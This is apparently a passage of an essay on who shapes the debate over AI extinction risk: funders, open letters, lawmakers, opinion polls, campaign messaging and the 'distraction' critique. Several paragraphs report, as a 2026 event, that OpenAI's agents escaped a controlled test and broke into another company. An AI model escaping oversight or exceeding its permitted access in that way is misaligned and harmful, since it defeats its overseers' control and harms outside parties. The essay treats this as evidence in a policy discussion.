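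Research groups differ in how much they depend on a single funder. Resolution, a new group, said in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that Coefficient would be its only funder at first, although it hopes to find others later. FAR.AI, another research group, reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its backers included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A group with several funders, like FAR.AI, could risk displeasing one of them.

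Funders sometimes react to what people say. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publicly withdrew a recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements, which it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The company that runs SFF's grant rounds also doesn't want to support people who spread calls for violence, or work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". Few people would object to the rule about violence, but the other rule is much vaguer, and a cautious applicant might drop a harsh but fair criticism because of it.

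*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that the AI safety community relies on close networks, shared jargon and personal reputation, and that a small group has an outsized influence on policy. They saw a risk of intellectual monoculture. Members of such a community may agree because its funders reward agreement or because the people who joined already agreed, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

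*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) analyses 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. That focus suits a company that wants to release a product, but someone worried about extinction would also choose it. For AI research in general, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that papers funded by large technology companies are cited more and are more insular. The extra citations could reflect influence, better equipment or stronger researchers.

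In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Papers on AI safety grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking papers on AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro conclude that the field has defined safety in a way that leaves out harm to Black people.

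Their method accounts for part of this result. They gave the models definitions under which work on discrimination counts as ethics and work on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe counts as safety, so a paper about racial bias would normally be classified as ethics even if its author was worried about safety. They defend the definitions as the ones that institutions now use. The growth of safety research and its separation from ethics are harder to attribute to the method. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors and finds that only 9.5% mix the two fields.

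The funders know about some of these dangers. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient's Alexander Berger warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats its grantees "almost like subcontractors". He says Coefficient spreads its AI money across different views of the future. He also says that donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025. In October 2026, Coefficient announced that by default it would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in. It gives the shares to a malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in the policies it pays people to study.

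These precautions are sensible, but the one about shares deals with greed, and the more common worry is conformity. Coefficient's recent plans may add to that worry. According to the September post, its staff see it as part of their job to help create organisations that they think should exist but don't. Founders who owe their organisation to a grantmaker's idea will probably find it hard to contradict that grantmaker.

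More funders might help. Lewars expects more than $37 billion in new donations from people who grew rich from AI, and wants some of it to go to rivals of Coefficient. He concedes that this could backfire, because when many funders can each act alone, a harmful project can go ahead if only the most optimistic of them supports it. The source of the money is a bigger problem for a wide debate, since much of it would come from employees and founders of the companies whose products are under discussion. Astralis is unusual in refusing money from the major AI companies and their staff.

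### Three public statements

People who don't work in the field can join the debate by signing a public statement. The best known was published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It is a single sentence, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement made it respectable to talk about extinction, but it committed nobody to any action. Because it used the word "alongside", signatories also didn't have to say whether AI should come before or after pandemics and nuclear war.

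In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which asked for much more. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual work) until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the *AI Safety Newsletter* covered it and called them a bipartisan coalition. They included Hinton and Bengio again, along with Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

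The demand for public buy-in gives ordinary people a veto in principle, but it doesn't specify how to determine whether the public has agreed. A poll, a referendum and a citizens' assembly could each produce a different result, and Bannon and Rice might well disagree about which one to trust.

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, and this time the signatories worked at the AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter asks for the ability to slow development rather than an immediate slowdown, explaining that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

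Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day has 1,134 signatures, about the number of people who worked in AI safety a year earlier. Willison put the number of signatures at 1,324 by early August. Only two years before, The Hill had reported a letter from 13 current and former AI company employees, six of them anonymous, who complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public.

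Signing the new letter took less courage than that comparison with 2024 suggests, because the employees' bosses had also changed their minds. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says that his company helped to shape the wording. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous, so some of them evidently still saw a risk.

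A long list of names can also hide disagreement. Amodei signed in 2023 and 2026 but not in 2025, which is consistent with believing the danger is real and wanting to keep building. Some companies whose staff signed the 2026 letter had promoted open AI models days earlier. Those two positions may prove hard to combine, because a developer can't withdraw a model once anyone can download it. Readers can't tell from a signature how a person would resolve such a conflict, or how many colleagues read the letter and declined to sign. Only 70 of the first signatories left a public comment, so more than nine in ten signed without publicly giving a reason.

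### Lawmakers, campaigners and states

Legislators can turn a concern into law, but they usually have much smaller disasters in mind. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Shulman and Thornley's threshold for a global catastrophe, 5 billion deaths, is a hundred million times higher. A legislator could vote for the California law without having any opinion on human extinction, which may be why it passed.

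For anything larger, the companies mostly write their own rules. Their published safety frameworks list the dangerous abilities that would make them hold back a model. Most of the frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva and Oduro point out that the frameworks came from "internal design rather than democratic deliberation". Company leaders also have access to government officials that few others have. Altman told reporters in July 2026 that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development.

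Campaign groups are tiny by comparison. In 2025 PauseAI, which organises protests, had the equivalent of about 20 full-time staff, and ControlAI, which lobbies politicians, had about 10. Still, by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In the United States, AI became an issue in the 2026 midterm elections. The first target of Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's law on frontier AI.

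Axios names "local data center opponents" among those who led earlier efforts to slow AI. Many of them care about electricity bills, water and noise, and may never have thought about existential risk. Yet a town that refuses a data centre affects the pace of AI more directly than most philosophers can. Unions also tend to come to the subject through other concerns. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike and won limits on the use of AI in their work, but those limits concerned pay and credit rather than human survival.

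Churches have more experience with extinction as a moral question. In the early 1980s, the US Catholic bishops wrote a pastoral letter on nuclear weapons. They heard from government officials, military experts and pacifists, published drafts, considered criticism and issued the final text in 1983. It was a deliberate debate among a narrow group of men, but it reached millions of parishioners who did not read strategy journals. The Church has taken part in the debate on AI in a more piecemeal way. For example, Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the 2025 statement.

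Governments decide whether any proposed measure can bind the whole AI industry, and the American and Chinese governments matter far more than the rest. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that each fears giving the other an advantage by slowing down first. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators continuing access to their systems. Landemore and Tang reply that evaluators who work for the companies and judge by the companies' own thresholds won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They therefore propose a citizens' assembly that is independent of both companies and governments.

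Most countries have had no part in the main international initiatives on AI governance. A United Nations advisory body looked at seven prominent ones in 2024 and found that only seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. The General Assembly responded in August 2025 by creating a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, and a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. It scheduled the first Dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva and excluded military uses of AI from the mandate. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's members over the objection of the United States.

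Taking part in negotiations can achieve little when the most powerful countries stay away, as happened with nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning them, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations and none has joined since. The treaty may have strengthened the moral case against nuclear weapons, but it has not removed any warheads from service. The Global Dialogue has one advantage over those negotiations: countries without frontier AI companies still buy the products, host data centres and can pass their own laws.

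| Group | How it takes part | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and institutes | Papers, forecasts, advice to officials | Which dangers people study, and the evidence everyone else uses |
| Philanthropic funders | Grants, founding new organisations | Which research and campaign groups exist, and how fast they grow |
| AI company leaders | Safety frameworks, private talks with governments | What to build, when to release it and when to stop |
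| AI company staff | Open letters, internal objections, resignations | Their employers' policies and how seriously officials take a warning |
| Legislators | Laws, hearings, budgets | Legal duties on companies and public spending on each risk |
| Campaign groups and local opponents | Protests, lobbying, planning objections | Which issues politicians take up, and where data centres go |
| Churches and unions | Moral teaching, strikes, collective bargaining | Their members' views, and how employers use AI |
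| The US and Chinese governments | Security policy, regulation, direct talks | Whether a slowdown could bind the leading developers in both countries |
| Other governments | UN votes, nominating experts, national laws | International norms and access to their own markets |
| The general public | Elections, petitions, answers to pollsters | Who holds office, and what politicians think they can get away with |

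## What does the wider public think, and how does it respond to warnings of extinction?

In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When Gallup asked Americans that month to name the country's most important problem, only about 1% mentioned computers or technology. Members of Congress will probably give the second number more weight when they decide what to work on.

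### How many people expect extinction?

Poll results depend on whether pollsters ask about concern, the size of the risk, or likelihood. When Quinnipiac asked adults how concerned they were, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll published in October. When the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters about likelihood in late May and early June, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, according to its *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

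These figures can all be right, because people can worry about a risk and take precautions against it while still thinking it unlikely. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned and tell The Argument that it isn't likely. As reported, none of the three questions set a date, so the answers combine people who expect a disaster within ten years with people who are thinking of the year 3000.

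Older polls gave lower figures. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 46% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race. This is hard to compare with the later figure of 73%, because "potentially threaten human survival" is a weaker phrase than "end the human race", and the pollsters and samples differ too. A question that Pew Research Center (2026) has repeated for years is a better guide to the trend. In December 2022, just after the launch of ChatGPT, 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share had risen to 52% by August 2023 and was 52% again in June 2026, though AI had improved a great deal in between.

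Pew's last survey came before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. Reuters/Ipsos polls cover the months that followed. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, which implies a margin of error of about three points, so the rise could be due to chance.

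Far fewer people name AI as an extinction risk without being prompted. Around the time of the 46% result, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, asked an open question about the likely causes of human extinction. About 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI. Most of those who told YouGov they were concerned would probably not have raised the subject on their own. The unprompted share may well be higher after the events of 2026, but confirming that would require asking the same question again.

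In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed Americans the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. About 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems deserved priority, while a smaller group denied that AI could cause extinction at all. In the organisation's 2024 survey of 1,452 British people, nuclear war came ahead of AI as a likely cause of extinction.

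Fear of nuclear war is widespread. In a YouGov poll from spring 2025, 45% of Americans and between 41% and 55% of people in each of five large European countries thought another world war was likely within five to ten years. Large majorities expected such a war to involve nuclear weapons, and between 25% and 44% thought it would kill most people in the world.

### Polls outside the United States

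Most recent polls on AI and extinction are American. One exception is a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) uses this survey to argue about how to campaign. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and 42% thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, compared with 33% who thought they did. But respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

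Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Eurobarometer survey in which over 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robots in the workplace positively, although 84% wanted careful management. Workers in Europe often have stronger legal protection than American workers, so they may be less afraid of new machines.

Much less is known about the rest of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that opinion in the global South may be quite different. The broadest recent survey, which did not focus on AI, was a Gallup poll that asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries to name their country's biggest problem between March and October 2025. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that the economy came first worldwide, while Americans put politics first. A global debate on existential risk would compete for attention with concerns about food prices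 and wages almost everywhere.

### How the wording changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American think tank that campaigns for binding government rules on the most powerful AI systems, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It recruited them from online panels that anyone can join. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), gives the results. AIPI also published the questions in full, which many campaigners don't do, so readers can judge how the wording may have affected the answers.

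AIPI asked voters twice about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, each time with a different alternative. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66% to 21%. AIPI described those measures as helping to prevent bioweapons and loss of human control. Campaigners for and against a ban could both cite this survey truthfully. Results from other polls vary too.

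| Poll | What people could choose | Share who chose or supported a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (2025), US adults | Whether to support an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, likely US voters, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults, September 2026 | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% |
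| AI Policy Institute, likely US voters, June 2026 | A temporary ban or mandatory safety measures | 21% |

The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the first of these polls, also published the Statement on Superintelligence, so the result suited it. But its questionnaire also found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% chose slowing down, far more than chose stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI rather than stop it. The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% bad. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Because so many pollsters got similar results with different wordings,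 it is safe to say that most Americans favour slower development with stricter rules, but it is much less clear how many want a complete stop.

Three of AIPI's most striking results come from questions that presented only one side. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the published questionnaire, includes an item stating that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should address it. Eighty-four percent of voters agreed. A voter who doubted the risk but wanted Congress to look into it had no good answer. This item is hard to reconcile with AIPI's statement that it used balanced framing and no items that push a position. Another 86% result, in favor of a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, came from a question that didn't mention what such a switch would cost or whether anyone could build it.

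When AIPI presented objections, support for other measures was lower but still solid. It asked about shared safety standards with other countries, warning that they might slow American companies while China carried on, and 55% were in favour, with 26% against. The policies differ, so wording can't explain the whole gap between 86% and 55%, but the 55% is a better guide for a politician to how voters might respond once a campaign against the policy had begun.

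Questions about competition with China are just as sensitive to wording. In AIPI's survey, 71% gave priority to keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage, against 17% for giving developers freedom to innovate. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world. Many people must want America to be ahead of China and also want AI to be safe, but the two pollsters asked them to make different trade-offs.

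The polls also differ on who is most worried. AIPI found that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. The Associated Press-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or older. I trust these two polls more on this point, because AIPI interviewed only likely voters and panels that anyone can join are known to give poor results for young adults.

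Party differences matter more, because the whole subject could become partisan. AIPI calls the gaps between the parties negligible, which was true for the off switch, favoured by 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. But only 49% of Republicans supported shared international standards, although AIPI says in a heading of its report that more than 65% of them supported every oversight measure it tested. The autumn polls found wider gaps on other questions. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. By then, President Trump had called the warnings a hoax. Republicans may have followed him, or the June questions may have been easier to agree with.

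### Why agreement puts so little pressure on governments

Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about. Politicians watch it because voters who agree with a policy but care more about other issues seldom punish anyone for ignoring it. Suppose 80% of voters want stricter AI rules but choose their candidate on the cost of living, while a few companies will spend millions to defeat anyone who votes for those rules. A candidate would lose few votes by siding with the companies. Political scientists have found that when the public pays little attention to an issue, officials and organised interests mostly decide the policy.

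The Argument asked voters in one poll whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct and which issues mattered most to them. Extinction seemed likely to 27% of voters, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% did both, since 25% thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two. That leaves about 4% who ranked AI that highly without thinking extinction likely, so even most voters who prioritize AI don't seem to expect it to kill everyone.

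People who think extinction is likely may not care more about it because they expect it long after their death, because they gave a quick answer to a strange question and soon forgot it, or because they see nothing useful to do. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who mentioned the film *Terminator* to the Associated Press, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Voting may also seem pointless, since few Americans think either party is better at handling AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. People might feel less powerless and see more point in voting if a party made a clear offer on AI.

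There is little sign that AI became a higher priority for voters in 2026. Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In its *Most Important Problem*, "advancement of computers/technology" was below half a percent in March, reached 1% in April, fell back from May to July and returned to 1% in August and September. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. Some worries about AI could be counted under other categories, such as jobs, but mentions of unemployment fell from 3% in March to 1% in September.

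Few people named other threats to humanity either. The environment, including climate change, got 1%, war in general 2%, and disease less than half a percent. The war in the Middle East got 7%, but most people who named it were presumably thinking of the war itself rather than human extinction.

AI may still affect elections through issues that voters don't think of as technology issues. Data centres, for example, became prominent in major races before the November 2026 midterms. In AIPI's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue.

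Salience can also change quickly. In early September 2001, 39% of Americans named an economic problem as the most important facing the country, but by mid-October, after the September 11 attacks, only 20% did. The share later rose from 22% in February 2007 to 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll with its editor, worries that it will also take a crisis to make AI salient. If he is right, the public will start to demand a policy when there is least time to discuss one, as happened with the Patriot Act.

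### The case against talking about extinction

Campaigners want the public to pay more attention to existential risk without waiting for a crisis, but they disagree about whether warnings of extinction help. Trippenbach and colleagues say the warnings don't help, and they describe three psychological barriers. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk, so they do want the public to care about extinction.

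The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people defensive, so they cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging" with existential risk. This goes well beyond their evidence. They concede that nobody has tested the theory directly on messages about AI. Many Labs 4, a large replication project, also failed in 2022 to reproduce one of the theory's best-known results, which casts some doubt on the theory itself. And people often discuss mortal dangers, such as cancer and road accidents, when they think they can do something about them.

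Another barrier is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling. Suppose some ability of AI systems doubles every four months. It will be eight times as great after a year and 512 times as great after three. Someone who sees the first year's growth and assumes the same increase each year will expect it to be only 22 times as great after three years, and may therefore find a forecast of rapid change absurd. The bias is well documented, but it doesn't stop people from worrying about speed. Nearly two-thirds of Americans already say AI is developing too fast.

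The last barrier is that people remember and respond to information better when they can connect it with their own lives. Few can do that with a machine takeover, but any parent can imagine a child confiding in a chatbot. Search data seem to fit this explanation. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked at length with a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that search data are volatile and a poor guide to lasting political support.

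### What the message test measured

They also tested messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages on jobs did best, followed by those on children, and those on existential risk had the lowest average score.

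This method, known as maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because respondents can't rate them all excellent. For the same reason, it can't show whether a message works. One theme must come last even if all 18 messages would persuade someone to sign a petition, and the ranking could be the same if none would. The test also had no comparison group that saw no message, and nobody had to sign anything. The finding that existential risk came last is sound for these 18 messages, but Trippenbach and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it "fails to mobilize" people.

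Their summary says that existential risk was the weakest theme across all demographics, but their results put it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages on weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Since an engineered pandemic is on most lists of existential risks, people may have disliked the abstract wording of the extinction messages more than the scale of the danger. The winning theme also has a weakness, because people in focus groups cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

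The order of themes matches ordinary polls. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, about twice the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. A campaign that needs many signatures quickly would be wise to lead with jobs or children.

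The plan is to turn this everyday concern into rules that also reduce the larger risks. A law passed after a teenager's suicide might require safety tests before release, outside audits and legal liability, which could also help catch a more dangerous model. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental politics, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy merged into one cause. They admit this might not happen, and that politicians could stop at age limits for chatbots. I think the second possibility is the bigger weakness of their plan, because an age limit would satisfy many of the campaigning parents but do nothing about a bioweapon.

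Such a campaign would not settle any existential-risk priorities either. A million people could demand protection for children without deciding whether AI should come before nuclear war, or what chance of extinction is worth taking for faster medical research. To decide those questions they would have to discuss extinction, and the message test provides almost no evidence of how well they would do it. Few people would volunteer to spend three weeks hearing evidence about accounting fraud, but when a court summons and briefs them as jurors, they can usually follow the case. Organisers of a public discussion about extinction could likewise choose participants by lot and pay them, so they wouldn't need a top-scoring slogan to attract people.

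### How people judge extinction when someone asks

Experiments by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber come closer to measuring this ability. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), they asked members of the public and students in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes, much as Parfit had done: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Participants then said which gap was larger, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. In this study, which Shulman and Thornley cite, a prompt about long-term consequences raised the share who chose the second gap from 23% to 50%.

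Further versions of the question help to explain the low first figure. When the victims were zebras instead of people, roughly twice as many participants thought extinction was uniquely bad. The share rose by about as much when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them. In both versions participants had less human death and suffering to think about, so the loss of everything that would have come afterwards stood out more. People who hear "80% of humanity dies" seem to be so struck by the deaths that they don't think about the distant future.

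These experiments suggest that people can engage with the idea of extinction. Participants compared it with other disasters, and many judged it differently after one extra consideration, much as one would hope in a good discussion. But if one sentence can double the share of people who hold a moral view, that view may not be very firm. A longer discussion would show whether the new judgment lasts. The experiments also didn't test motivation, and someone who agrees that extinction would be the worst outcome may still be preoccupied with everyday concerns such as rent.

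### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

Millions of people once campaigned against a threat to human survival. In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with checks to prevent cheating. In March 1982 more than 150 town meetings in Vermont endorsed this "freeze", usually after public discussion. That June, perhaps a million people marched in New York. In the autumn, voters approved freeze proposals in most of the states that had them on the ballot, including California. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983.

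The freeze campaign shows that fear of annihilation can bring ordinary people to meetings, marches and polling stations. It also had a one-sentence demand that a town could vote on, which many warnings about AI lack. But support for the freeze had the same weakness as support for AI rules. About 70% of Americans favoured a freeze in general, and far fewer did when pollsters added that the Soviet Union might cheat or keep an advantage.

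The campaign never achieved a nuclear freeze. President Reagan opposed it, the Senate rejected it, American missiles arrived in Europe in late 1983, and Reagan won 49 states the next year. Some historians think the movement pushed him towards the arms talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Others give most of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. Either way, wide public attention and majority support gave the campaign some influence over a determined president but did not let it set his policy.

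In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among the films that raised an issue's salience and mobilised the public. The evidence for that is weaker than the film's reputation suggests, since surveys before and after the broadcast found little change in what Americans thought about arms policy, and the nuclear freeze campaign had peaked more than a year earlier. The film did affect President Reagan, who wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

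Trippenbach and colleagues recognize that the nuclear case is a problem for their argument, and reply that nuclear war was never as abstract as an AI takeover. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and in 1983 many still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that warnings of extinction can work once people have seen a smaller version of the danger. For AI, the nearest equivalent so far is the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which killed nobody and which most people could not picture. The message test took place nine months before the break-in, so repeating it with the same 18 messages would be a cheap way to find out whether the break-in made extinction easier to imagine.

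## What keeps the debate narrow?

Many people never join a debate about extinction because other problems seem more pressing, or because of the psychological barriers that Trippenbach and colleagues describe. Those who do want to join face other obstacles. Researchers quarrel over whether extinction deserves discussion at all. AI companies hold much of the evidence, rich groups try to influence the politicians who would have to act, and the technology may change before a careful discussion ends.

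### The quarrel over present harms

In June 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) quotes the editorial's complaint that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". This is one version of the distraction argument. Its supporters think that time, money and laws devoted to a hypothetical catastrophe are taken from people whom AI already harms. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography among those harms.

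The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had made a similar case against the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Their AI Snake Oil article, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, matched each of the letter's fears with something that was already happening. On the fear of floods of propaganda, they cited the news site CNET, which had used an automated tool to draft 77 personal finance articles and later found errors in 41. On the fear that all jobs would end, they cited workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic text for ChatGPT. They also said that science-fiction worries had "diverted resources" from real risks, but gave no figures for this.

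Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) put a dilemma to the people who signed the extinction statement. If existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders who signed should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger depends on a scientific advance that nobody can foresee, more urgent harms should come first. This was a good challenge in 2023, when most signatories probably thought the danger was some way off. It has been harder to defend since the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, although that was still very far from extinction. Lazar and his co-authors also wanted the debate to include the question of "whether there is, anywhere, a democratic majority for creating such systems at all".

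In *AI and the falling sky*, published in a medical journal, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) compare warnings of existential risk from AI to a Buddhist story in which a fruit falls on a hare's head and the hare starts a stampede by announcing the end of the world. They object that technology leaders who lead the ethical debate have a conflict of interest, because their companies profit from AI. They also cite a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found none from Africa or South America. They want people to take existential risk from AI seriously, but to rank it against other existential risks, the possible benefits of AI and the harms occurring now.

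None of these critics explains in much detail how one worry displaces another. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain more in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people copy each other's choice of what to worry about, so attention concentrates in one place. Rules can also conflict. A ban on releasing powerful models openly might make it harder for an AI to escape human control, but it would also protect the largest companies from competitors and make models harder to inspect. This conflict seems to be the strongest part of their case, because it would remain even if attention were unlimited.

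Some people who warn of extinction have been dismissive of other dangers. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". This is true, but they matter until then, for example to someone in prison because of a faulty face match.

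### Replies to the distraction argument

Price, a philosopher who helped to run two Cambridge centres on AI and existential risk, thinks that *Nature* overlooked a basic rule of safety. He calls it "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people. NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk from AI that could threaten the species.

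By that standard, someone who is 99.9% sure that AI won't cause extinction should still want people to work on the risk. Price is right that *Nature*'s editors couldn't have been certain enough to dismiss the danger. But his rule shows only that a risk deserves some attention, and the debate is mostly about how much. Richards and his co-authors point out that an asteroid could also wipe out humanity, yet the world spends little on preventing that. They accept that research on extinction from AI should continue and object only to making it a global priority, so the two sides are closer than their headlines suggest.

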